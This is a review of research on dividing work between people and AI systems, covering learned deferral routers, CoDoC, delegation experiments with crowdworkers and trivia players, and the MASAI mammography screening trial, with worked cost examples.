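To train a router with Mozannar and Sontag's method, an organization needs the information the model sees, the correct answer and a person's decision for each past case. Many organizations record the decision but never find out whether it was correct. An insurer learns about some wrongful refusals through appeals, but it rarely finds out which of the claims it paid were fraudulent.

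Fully automating part of the work creates another gap, because no human decisions exist for the automated cases. If staff saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, their decisions don't show how well they would have decided alone. Staff also leave, and their replacements may make different mistakes. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people's mistakes tend to follow common patterns. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on training with missing expert decisions and controlling how much work each expert receives.

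A router also needs enough data. Estimating a 5% human error rate to within about two percentage points takes around 450 cases, and routing requires estimates of how that rate varies between types of case. Researchers have had trouble getting such records too, which is why Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers. Mozannar and Sontag's experiments also relied heavily on synthetic experts. The evidence for the mathematics of routers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they work in any workplace.

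### CoDoC, a learned hand-off for medical images

CoDoC, a system from Google and Google DeepMind, needs less data because it uses only the diagnostic AI's confidence score, not the image. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, a preprint of a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. A hospital can add CoDoC to a commercial AI without retraining the AI or having access to its inner workings.

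CoDoC learns from a set of past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. For each score, it estimates whether relying on the clinicians would be better than relying on the AI, given how the hospital weighs missed disease against false alarms. It then defers to the clinicians in the range of scores where relying on them is better. With few positive cases, many ranges may fit the past data equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across nearby scores to single out one range. Smoothing helped on a small dataset, but on the large ones a plain search for the best thresholds did as well.

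The table shows some of the results. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears.

| Task (sensitivity / specificity) | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers and arbitration | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
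| Tuberculosis X-rays, manufacturer 3 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, manufacturer 5 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

In the UK data, from 25,856 women, CoDoC cut human reads per case from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues also report 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the preprint suggest closer to 20%. The US result looks more impressive but is less certain, because that test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one case changes the sensitivity by about three percentage points.

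In the tuberculosis tests, CoDoC significantly improved three of five commercial systems but not the two most accurate ones, from manufacturers 4 and 5. To see whether a better method could have improved those two, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and train on the test answers. Even then, it hardly improved on them. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a hand-off system, because if a rule fitted to the test answers doesn't help, no rule based on that AI's score will.

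A drawback of using only the score is that CoDoC couldn't take age into account. It still deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI was less reliable. This recovered much of the accuracy that the AI lost on this group, but CoDoC didn't outperform the human reader. A written rule about age might have done better there.

Every CoDoC result comes from replaying old cases in simulated workflows, which Google DeepMind (2023) calls hypothetical. The clinicians had read those images as part of their normal work, and they might read differently if they received only the cases the AI passed on. Prospective trials in mammography have since tested other ways of sorting cases by AI score.

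*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later applied CoDoC's approach to staging liver fibrosis from CT scans. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the model was better at early fibrosis. The combined system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

### Handing over where people and AI disagree

Some systems route cases according to whether a person and the AI disagree. This saves no work if both have to decide every case first. *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) therefore tries to predict which chest X-rays a radiologist and the AI would disagree about. Such a predictor can learn from logs of past readings even if no one has established the correct diagnosis, which removes one of the main obstacles to training a router.

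In data from an X-ray tool already in use, Sanchez and colleagues found an average disagreement rate of 6.5% and an expected 4.8% reduction in clinicians' workload. They conclude that the approach could balance risk and workload if the predictor raised fewer false alarms. Because disagreement is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. For example, a predictor that catches 52 of the 65 disagreements in 1,000 X-rays and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would send 146 X-rays to a radiologist, who would have agreed with the AI on 94 of them.

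A prediction of disagreement also doesn't indicate who is right. The AI may be correct on most of the disputed cases, in which case handing them to people would make the results worse. When the AI and people make the same mistake, nothing triggers a review.

Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó (2026), in *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I*, treat disagreement as a matter of degree. They compare how often the person and the AI have chosen each action in a given situation, and use two thresholds to separate agreement, disagreement and a middle region. In the middle region, a rule specific to the situation determines whose action goes ahead. The framework is theoretical, and the paper doesn't include an experiment with people.

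### Rules that an algorithm finds and people learn

Routers and thresholds don't produce rules that people can read, such as "if the comment contains this word, trust the model". Mozannar, Sontag and other colleagues tried to learn such rules from data. In an earlier study, they had asked people to describe the regions where an AI did well or badly. Only half of the participants described the regions accurately, and those who did performed significantly better. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, they automated both finding the regions and describing them.

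The method, IntegrAI, starts with a set of cases. For each case, the researchers have the correct answer, the AI's answer, what people answered by themselves, and whether people chose to rely on the AI when they could. A separate model converts each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images or questions end up close together.

The algorithm then searches this space for a region, defined by a center, a radius and a weight for each dimension. It labels the region "use the AI" or "ignore the AI" and measures how much people would gain by following that label instead of their habits. A region where the AI is much better than people has little value if people already rely on it there. The researchers can also limit a region's size and require that most of its cases favor the same choice. The algorithm adds regions one at a time. Where regions overlap, the majority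 label applies. Outside all regions, the default is for people to carry on as before.

Next, a large language model describes the region from 15 examples inside it and five outside. The algorithm finds the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, and adds both to the examples. The model then writes a new description. For one set of road images, the first description was of highways at night in various weather. It didn't mention the lack of traffic because the image captions mentioned cars only when there were some. A busy street at night was added as a counterexample, and after two rounds the description specified an uncongested highway.

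Finally, people take a short course with one lesson per region. In each lesson, they try an example and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the region's description, how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and more examples. They repeat the lessons they got wrong.

A person still decides every case and uses these rules to judge when to accept the AI's answer, whereas Lai and colleagues' delegation rules hand some cases to the AI. The user studies of these rules therefore test whether people can learn a boundary, not what happens when software enforces it.

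The main study asked online participants whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. Each condition had 50 people, who judged 20 images each.

| Condition | Accuracy | Used the AI's answer | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | – | 5.4 |
| People with AI, no training | 77.2% | 16.5% | 7.8 |
| Training | 82.6% | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| Training and recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% | 7.6 |
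| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 21.4% | 8.7 |

Training raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with untrained people who also had the AI (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). Some people saw recommendations beside the AI's answer on whether to use it. Neither condition with recommendations differed significantly from no training. People given both training and recommendations were slower than those given only training. They also used the AI's answer far more often, which is hard to explain because recommendations alone had no such effect.

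The researchers also tried a simpler course that used regions from another algorithm and gave examples and feedback but no descriptions. It reached 80.4%, which wasn't significantly better than no training. They take this as a sign that the benefit came from more than familiarity with the task. But the two courses' results were only 2.2 points apart, which could easily be chance, and the courses differed in both the regions and the teaching.

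In the second study, participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The AI alone got 72.9% right and people alone got 52.8%. Training made no difference to people working with the AI, who got 75.0% without it and 74.4% with it. Those who saw recommendations without training got 69.8% and took about six seconds longer per question, although the drop in accuracy wasn't significant after correction (p = 0.101). The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations often showed when it was unsure. Everyone, including the untrained groups, had also received a summary of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, which may have reduced the benefit of training.

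An organization would have to check such regions carefully before turning them into delegation rules. When the researchers tested IntegrAI on artificial regions, it scored between 0.02 and 0.17 for matching the true regions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Competing methods scored no higher than 0.11. Regions that only roughly overlap with the true ones can still make useful lessons, but an organization that delegates a region needs to know which cases it contains. The description of a region is also only approximate, so a manager might approve "uncongested highways at night" while the software applies a neighborhood of embeddings that includes some busy streets.

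### How the methods compare

| Method | Evidence on accuracy | Data needed | Readability | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | More precise than the model alone in Lai and colleagues' experiment | Cases to browse, and correct answers to check the rules | High | Anyone who knows the work |
| Score threshold | Good when scores separate right answers from wrong ones | Correct answers, the AI's scores and people's error rate | The number is clear, but the cases it selects aren't | A manager can move it |
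| Learned router | Best in theory, with mostly simulated people in tests | Correct answers and human decisions on the same cases | Low | Specialists, by retraining it |
| Discovered rules | A gain in one of two user studies, with people still deciding | The same as a router, plus records of when people rely on the AI | High, but approximate | Anyone can drop a rule, but finding new ones takes an algorithm |

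No published study appears to have tested all four approaches on the same cases. Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with a plain threshold search, and Mozannar and Sontag compared their router with confidence-based methods. Lai and colleagues reported a threshold test only for Reddit. IntegrAI's developers compared it with other ways of finding regions but not with a router, though they say they would have considered learning to defer if accuracy had been the only goal.

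A fair test would give each method the same AI, labeled cases and amount of reviewer time, and have people actually decide the cases it hands over. Routers would probably do best with tens of thousands of past cases and a stable staff. With only a few hundred cases, a threshold and one or two written rules might do about as well, because there would be too little data to learn much else.

An organization can also combine these methods. It could use a router's results to find groups of cases where people do better than the AI, write rules for the clearest groups, and apply a threshold to the rest. The written rules would be the quickest part to change. If a garage starts submitting fake windshield claims, the insurer can add "if the claim comes from this garage, a person decides" the same afternoon. A router would need new examples of the fraud, with correct answers and staff decisions, before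 it could learn to send those claims to a person.

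## How people behave at the hand-off

Thresholds and routers depend on estimates of how accurate people are, which usually come from past records. But once an AI takes over some of the cases, people may work differently on the rest. If they choose which cases to hand over, they may also choose badly.

### Crowdworkers who could pass images to an AI

People seem to be poor judges of which cases to hand over, at least when they decide one case at a time. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) compared people who could delegate to an AI with an AI that could delegate to people. The combination beat the AI alone only when the AI did the delegating.

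In the main experiment in the team's working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels for each. Some also had a button that passed the image to an image-recognition model. They knew how accurate the model was but didn't see its answers, and they earned five cents for each correct answer, whether it was theirs or the model's.

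| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect choice between person and AI on every image | 89.9% |

People who could delegate did not do significantly better than people working alone (p = 0.12). They would have scored higher by passing every image to the AI.

The AI delegated an image whenever its confidence was below people's average accuracy, which is an ordinary score threshold. Participants in this condition classified all 100 images, just like the people working alone. The researchers worked out afterward which of their answers the AI would have used, so no real hand-off took place. The 87% is good evidence for the threshold, but it doesn't show how people behave when an AI gives them work.

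Fügener and colleagues think people delegated poorly because they lacked metaknowledge, meaning an accurate sense of what they do and don't know. On images that at least 70% of people got right, participants delegated more often as the images got harder. On more difficult images, how often they delegated was unrelated to difficulty.

The researchers also considered two other explanations, that people don't know a good strategy and that they don't want to rely on an AI. In an experiment, 453 workers rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate any image they rated below 4. For another group, software did this automatically. The share of images delegated rose from 13% without advice to about 34% in both groups, so people were willing to follow the strategy. But accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with advice and 77.5% with automatic delegation,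 which was no better than the AI alone.

The certainty ratings were somewhat informative. Among images that people without advice kept for themselves, they got 43% right when they rated their certainty 1 and 87% when they rated it 4. They were still wrong about roughly one in eight of the images they felt sure of. The images people were unsure of also seem to have been hard for the AI. If the group with automatic delegation got 87% of its own images right, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of the images it received, far below its average. A rule of delegating when uncertain doesn't account for whether the AI is likely to do better.

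Feedback didn't help workers in a 2021 experiment. Those who saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every image delegated 12.4% of images and got 54.4% right, compared with 12.0% and 53.4% for those without feedback. Accuracy was much lower than in the earlier experiments, in line with other findings about Mechanical Turk during the pandemic.

Fügener and colleagues conclude that people weren't averse to using the AI. The feedback experiment makes this less certain, because the median worker delegated only one image in 100 despite seeing the AI's results throughout. Some workers may have been reluctant to delegate, and others may not have been paying much attention.

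Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking study were also overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that participants gave the AI's probabilities too little weight almost entirely because they overrated their own information, not because they distrusted the AI.

### Trivia players who could mute an AI

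*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in which experienced trivia players delegated much better. The 23 players formed nine teams, and before a game each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents. A moderator read out each question clue by clue, and any person or AI could buzz in and answer. A correct answer earned ten points, while a wrong one could lose the team five and kept all its members from answering that question again.

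The researchers recorded 387 delegation decisions over 24 quiz matches. Nobody could check an AI's answer before the AI buzzed, but between questions a team could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One team did so after an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

An estimated eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have with their AI teammates active throughout. These teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The ninth, a strong team, muted its AI teammates too readily and lost points they would have won.

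The timing was much worse. Only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The teams may still have gained so much because a muting that comes two questions late prevents mistakes for the rest of a 20-question game. The early mutings came 9.8 questions too soon on average. The paper also reports that the average muting was 3.4 questions early, but this doesn't fit the other figures, because the average would be only about 1.8 questions early even if the late mutings had been perfectly timed.

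All these gains are estimates, because nobody knows whether a person would have answered correctly if an AI hadn't buzzed first. They also leave out the bonus questions teams earned by answering correctly.

An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it. Teams also muted AIs up to 30% more often on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music, and let them answer on literature and military history. Since each game had a theme, muting an AI for a music game was close to following a topic-based delegation rule. Gor and colleagues recommend giving people controls of this kind instead of a single on/off switch.

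### Why the players did better

Part of the difference comes from how each study measured success. Being able to delegate closed about 13% of the gap between the crowdworkers' results when working alone and the results of a perfect choice on every image. The trivia teams were measured against a team that only had to choose the best time to mute each AI, which is a much easier standard to approach. The tournament's questions also targeted known weaknesses of AI, so the AIs' failures may have been unusually easy to notice.

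The players were experts, averaging 3.2 years of competitive experience. Their expertise may have helped, but Fügener and colleagues cite earlier research in which training barely improved people's metaknowledge. In the tournament, too, the teams that were best at answering questions weren't the best at using AI. Knowing about AI could matter more than knowing the subject. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, cites a finding by Pinski and colleagues that AI-literate people delegate in line with their own assessments, but that helps only if the assessments are accurate.

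Players also learned from seeing how their AI teammates did over many questions. On bonus questions, where teams saw suggestions from two AIs before giving a final answer, they got better at choosing between conflicting suggestions, picking the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% later on.

Feedback helped the players but not the crowdworkers, probably because the two groups had to learn different things from it. The players had to judge an AI from its record, and knowing that it had just missed three music questions helped them predict how it would do on the next one. The crowdworkers already knew the AI's average accuracy and had to judge their own ability on each new image. Learning that they had mislabeled a terrier did little to help them predict whether they would recognize the next object. If so, people should be better at using a record of results to write rules for whole categories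 than at deciding case by case whether to delegate.

Stakes may also have mattered. A player's team lost points in front of everyone for a wrong answer, while a crowdworker lost five cents. Higher stakes should make people pay more attention, but they could also lead a team to overreact to one embarrassing mistake, as the very early mutings suggest. Neither study varied expertise or stakes, so how much each contributed is unknown.

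### Which tasks people want to delegate

People may also reject an AI for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Lubars and Tan asked crowdworkers about 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to reading a bedtime story, in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019). Participants chose among four options: no AI, a person leading with help from AI, AI leading with help from a person, and full automation. They most often wanted the person to lead with help from AI, and no task had an average preference for full automation.

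People's willingness to delegate was most closely related to their trust in the AI's ability (a correlation of 0.52 for tasks they would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would give to an expert). After correction for multiple comparisons, it had no statistically significant relationship with a task's perceived risk or, for tasks people would do themselves, with their confidence in their own ability. The lack of a clear link to confidence may be part of the crowdworkers' difficulty with delegation, since delegating well requires comparing the AI's ability with one's own.

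The survey is from 2019, and opinions may well have changed since. It collected only about ten ratings per task, and people rating the same task disagreed widely. Lubars and Tan also asked about whole tasks, and none of their four options was conditional delegation. Someone who wouldn't let an AI schedule all their meetings might let it schedule those with close colleagues.

### What kind of work is left

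The cases a rule leaves to people may be harder than average, as they were in the fact-checking experiment. Past records can show whether the cases are harder, but not whether people will become more careful, more tired or less skilled once the rule takes effect.

The cases left to people aren't always harder for them. In Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues' *Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a learned router gave people the distorted images they seemed likely to classify better than the AI would. The researchers assigned 196 participants to three groups, and each participant classified 20 images.

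| Group | Accuracy | Satisfaction (1–5) | Confidence in own ability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router's images, told about the AI | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Router's images, not told | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random images | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The AI alone would have gotten 75.8% of all images right, but only 60% of those the router sent to people. Dividing the work between people and the AI raised overall accuracy to 80.0%. The formula for a rule's gain over full automation implies that people received about 17% of the images.

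Hemmer and colleagues say that delegation improved people's performance, partly by making them more confident. A simpler explanation is that the router gave them images they were good at. The researchers measured confidence only after the task, so participants may have felt confident because the task had gone well. Still, being told about the router did not make people less satisfied, which is encouraging for staff who worry about taking work from an AI.

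Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied the opposite situation, in which people received cases that were hard for everyone. The task was to spot animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Individual volunteers had labeled 96.1% of a set of images correctly, and the AI got 97.2% right. A threshold system deferred to people the 1% of images on which the AI was least reliable compared with them. New participants judged a sample of these images with no information about the AI and got only 58.4% right.

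This exaggerates the effect of the case mix, because the participants were less practiced than the volunteers and the researchers had chosen images so that the AI was wrong on exactly half. The AI's own accuracy is a cleaner measure of how hard the deferred images were. It was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of all those it deferred.

The deferred images were also more likely to contain an animal: 46% did, compared with about 30% of all the camera images. Someone who expects deferred images to be empty as often as the full set may stop looking for an animal in a difficult one too soon.

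Difficult cases also take longer. Bondi and colleagues estimate that an easy image takes one second and a difficult one five to ten. They calculate that deferral would cut a month's work from 302 hours to about three, but they reach 302 hours by allowing ten seconds for every image. If easy images take one second each, the work would take about 33 hours without deferral. Deferral would then save about 91% of the work, although it removes 99% of the images.

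The permit office could make the same mistake by assuming that every application takes two minutes. If a renewal takes 80 seconds and a new application takes three minutes, delegating renewals saves 133 hours of staff time, not 200.

### Fatigue and skill

Fügener and colleagues expect people to enjoy their work more if an AI takes the easy cases, because routine classification is boring. That may be true for an hour, but over a full day easy cases also provide a break, and a queue of only difficult ones could be exhausting. Simple cases are also often how new employees learn. If the AI handles every renewal, a new employee at the permit office has to start with the applications that even experienced staff find difficult.

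These experiments were too short to show whether people tire over weeks of difficult cases or lose skills over months. Hemmer and colleagues' task took about ten minutes, Fügener and colleagues' about an hour, and the trivia sessions about two hours.

The office could protect some skills by leaving 5% of renewals, chosen at random, with staff. That would take ten hours for each 10,000 applications and lead to about 12 more mistakes. It would also give the office current figures on how staff compare with the AI, which it would otherwise lack.

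### What to tell people about a deferred case

Bondi and colleagues' main experiment tested whether people do better if they know that the AI deferred a case. Each of 198 participants judged 80 images, all of which the AI had deferred. The message beside an image could mention the deferral, the AI's prediction, both or neither.

Telling people only that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9% (p < 0.001). The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image, but they didn't record how long people took. Agarwal and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's prediction was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%.

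Seeing only the AI's prediction reduced people's accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points. It raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong, which was the case for half of the images in the experiment. Correct predictions could help less because people already tended to agree with the AI's correct answers. The AI was right somewhat more often on the full set of deferred images, where the same effects would produce a loss of about 0.7 points.

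An office might not get the same benefit from telling staff that the AI deferred a case. The participants saw the message on only half of their images, so it may have worked by making those images stand out. Under a delegation rule, staff receive only cases the AI didn't decide, so they would see the message on every case and could easily start to ignore it.

The benefit also didn't appear in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, where people who knew about the AI scored only 0.8 points higher than those who didn't. But if the groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to 5 points, so an effect as large as the one Bondi and colleagues found is still possible. In the earlier study of clinicians, knowing that the AI had abstained led to more false negatives. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their results to hold for every task, so organizations should test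 a message with their own staff.

### Effort and the quality of the AI

People may also put in less effort as an AI improves. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employee and an AI who both try to find a good project for an organization. The AI succeeds with probability E. The employee chooses how hard to work, and more effort brings a higher chance of success but costs the employee more. If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI fails. With a simple cost function:

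employee's chance of success = b·(1 − E)

chance that at least one succeeds = E + (1 − E)·b·(1 − E)

Suppose b, the employee's gain from a good project, is 0.8, and the employee and the organization want the same project.

| AI's chance of success | Employee's chance | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 75% | 20% | 80% |
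| 90% | 8% | 91% |

An organization is worse off with an AI that succeeds half the time than with no AI, because the employee relies on it too much. The organization gains only when the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time.

An employee who prefers a different project from the AI's works harder when given the final say, because they can then choose their own project if they find it. In a 2020 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Athey says it can make sense to leave people in charge even when the AI would decide better, because this motivates them to pay attention. An organization might even prefer a less reliable AI, or one whose choices employees dislike, to make them work harder. But in the model, a better AI still helps if its quality has little effect on employees' effort, or if their aims are very different from the organization's.

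This is a theoretical argument without data, and it applies most directly to people who back up an AI or approve its actions. A delegation rule largely avoids the problem because the AI makes no decision on cases outside the rule, so staff can't rely on it for the answer. The problem could return if the office shows staff the AI's recommendation anyway, or if they believe someone will check their work later.

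The measured effects on effort vary. When Agarwal and colleagues showed people the AI's probabilities, participants opened the search link on 37% of statements instead of 42%. The researchers estimate that this reduced effort had little effect on accuracy. They also cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%.

In Qi and Wang's *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), workers have limited time and choose how much of it to spend on each project. If they judge the AI's ability correctly, a better AI lets them spend less time per project and complete more projects successfully. If they overrate it, they cut their effort too far, and over some range a better AI reduces total output. If they underrate it, a better AI still raises output, but by less. In Athey and colleagues' model, the employee knows exactly how good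 the AI is but makes all the effort and gets only part of the benefit. Correcting people's beliefs would therefore help in Qi and Wang's model, but in Athey and colleagues' model the organization would have to change incentives or who decides.

A designer can also try to predict how people will respond. *Who Should Do What?*, a 2025 paper, models a coordinator that gives each task to the AI, a person, or the AI with human review. People adjust their effort to the AI's accuracy, and the coordinator looks for a stable division of work that accounts for this. The approach did well in numerical simulations, but using it in an office would require knowing how much staff reduce their effort.

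### How much accuracy the permit office can lose

The permit office's rule assumes that staff will still get 90.5% of new applications right after the AI takes over renewals. The table shows how the results for 10,000 applications change if they don't. Costs include $20 for each mistake and $1 for each human decision.

| Arrangement | Staff accuracy on new applications | Mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
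| Rule | 90.5% | 560 | $15,200 |
| Rule | 88.5% | 640 | $16,800 |
| Rule | 86.5% | 720 | $18,400 |
| Rule | 84.5% | 800 | $20,000 |
| Staff decide everything | 90.5% | 800 | $26,000 |
| AI decides everything | – | 1,000 | $20,000 |

A loss of six percentage points erases the rule's accuracy gain over human review. In this example, it also erases the cost advantage over full automation. The general formulas are:

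loss that erases the accuracy gain over human review = c·(a₁ − h₁) ÷ (1 − c)

loss that erases the cost advantage over full automation = h₂ − a₂ − r/L

If the office switches to the AI with half the error rate, staff are only 0.75 percentage points more accurate than the AI on new applications. If staff accuracy on those applications then fell by one point, the rule would be less accurate than full automation, which is already cheaper.

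Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking rule achieved a small gain over full automation, which would have disappeared if people's accuracy on the statements left to them had fallen by about 3.5 points. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, a single sentence about deferral made a difference that large.

To try to prevent such a loss, the office could use some of the time it saves to give staff an extra minute for each new application. This would take 67 hours and cost $2,000, and it would pay for itself if it raised staff accuracy by 2.5 points.

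It would also have to measure staff accuracy with the rule in force. For an 80% chance of detecting a six-point fall, it would need to check about 470 new applications from before the change and 470 from after. Detecting a two-point fall would take about 3,700 from each period, nearly every new application the office receives in a month.

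## Medical screening: trials of sorting cases by AI risk score

The permit office would struggle to check thousands of decisions before and after introducing a rule, but breast cancer screening programs routinely do something similar. They examine very large numbers of women, and cancer registries later record many of the cancers that screening missed. This makes screening the best real-world test of using an AI's score to decide how much human attention a case gets.

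### Two readers for every mammogram

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Radiologists can decide difficult cases together in a consensus meeting. The program then either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests. A recall that finds no cancer is a false positive. The detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear result and the next screening round. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, and their rate is a central measure of how well a program works.

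Double reading is a fixed allocation, because an obviously normal image gets the same two readings as a difficult one. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, finding one more cancer takes about 2,300 second readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

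### The MASAI trial

Lång and colleagues' trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested a rule that assigns a second reader only to the examinations with the highest AI risk scores. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

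In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. If the software failed to produce a score, the examination got standard double reading, which is a cautious default.

The readers also saw the AI's score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images without marks and could then display the AI's marks on suspicious areas. The software flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

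The results at screening come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues' *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025). The final report, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026), adds two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
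|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. A rule like this can't cut readings by much more than half, because every examination still gets one reader. Lång and colleagues didn't measure the time saved, but they estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women. The detection rate rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no change in false positives.

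The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase. Because the rule saves so much work, the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of them. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The rule therefore stayed narrowly within the accepted limit, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have fewer (82 against 93), but the difference could easily be due to chance. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

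The AI group's higher sensitivity reflects 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some may be cancers that the next screening round would have found at a later stage, and others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm.

The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and the increase was mostly in small tumors that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be overdiagnosed. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, with 100 in the AI group compared with 67 in the control group. Later screening rounds should show how many of the additional cancers were worth finding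 early.

The Capital Region of Denmark has also used an AI score since November 2021 to decide whether one or two readers review each mammogram. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* describes a retrospective analysis of the change. The analysis is weaker evidence about cancer detection than MASAI, because other things may have changed over the same period.

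### A person still read every image

The AI in MASAI could not clear or recall anyone, so its delegated region, in the terms used for the insurer, was empty. The rule only determined how many people looked at each image. Radiologists decided whom to recall, and they recalled only 38.9% of the women with the extra-high-risk flag, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false positives.

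So the trial tested a conditional allocation of human effort, not conditional delegation, but its data help estimate what delegation would do. Lång and colleagues broke down the AI group's results by score for the first 80,000 women in the trial. The last column of the table is based on an assumed rate of 50 readings an hour at every score and excludes consensus meetings.

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer |
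|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 100 hours |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | About half an hour |

If the AI alone had cleared every examination that scored 1 to 7, screening would have missed six of the 244 cancers, or 2.5%. There would have been about 81% fewer readings than in the control group, instead of 44% fewer.

That estimate may be too favorable. Readers knew which examinations had low scores, so they may have looked less carefully and missed cancers they would otherwise have found. The AI also assessed only the images, while 114 of the 440 recalls among examinations that scored 1 to 9 were due to symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A rule that lets the AI decide when the score is 7 or lower would therefore also need to require that the woman reports no symptoms.

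### Letting the AI clear examinations alone

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated an arrangement they call decision referral. The AI clears examinations that score below a lower threshold, and a "safety net" treats those above an upper threshold as suspicious. A radiologist decides the cases in between, just as CoDoC sends a middle range of scores to people.

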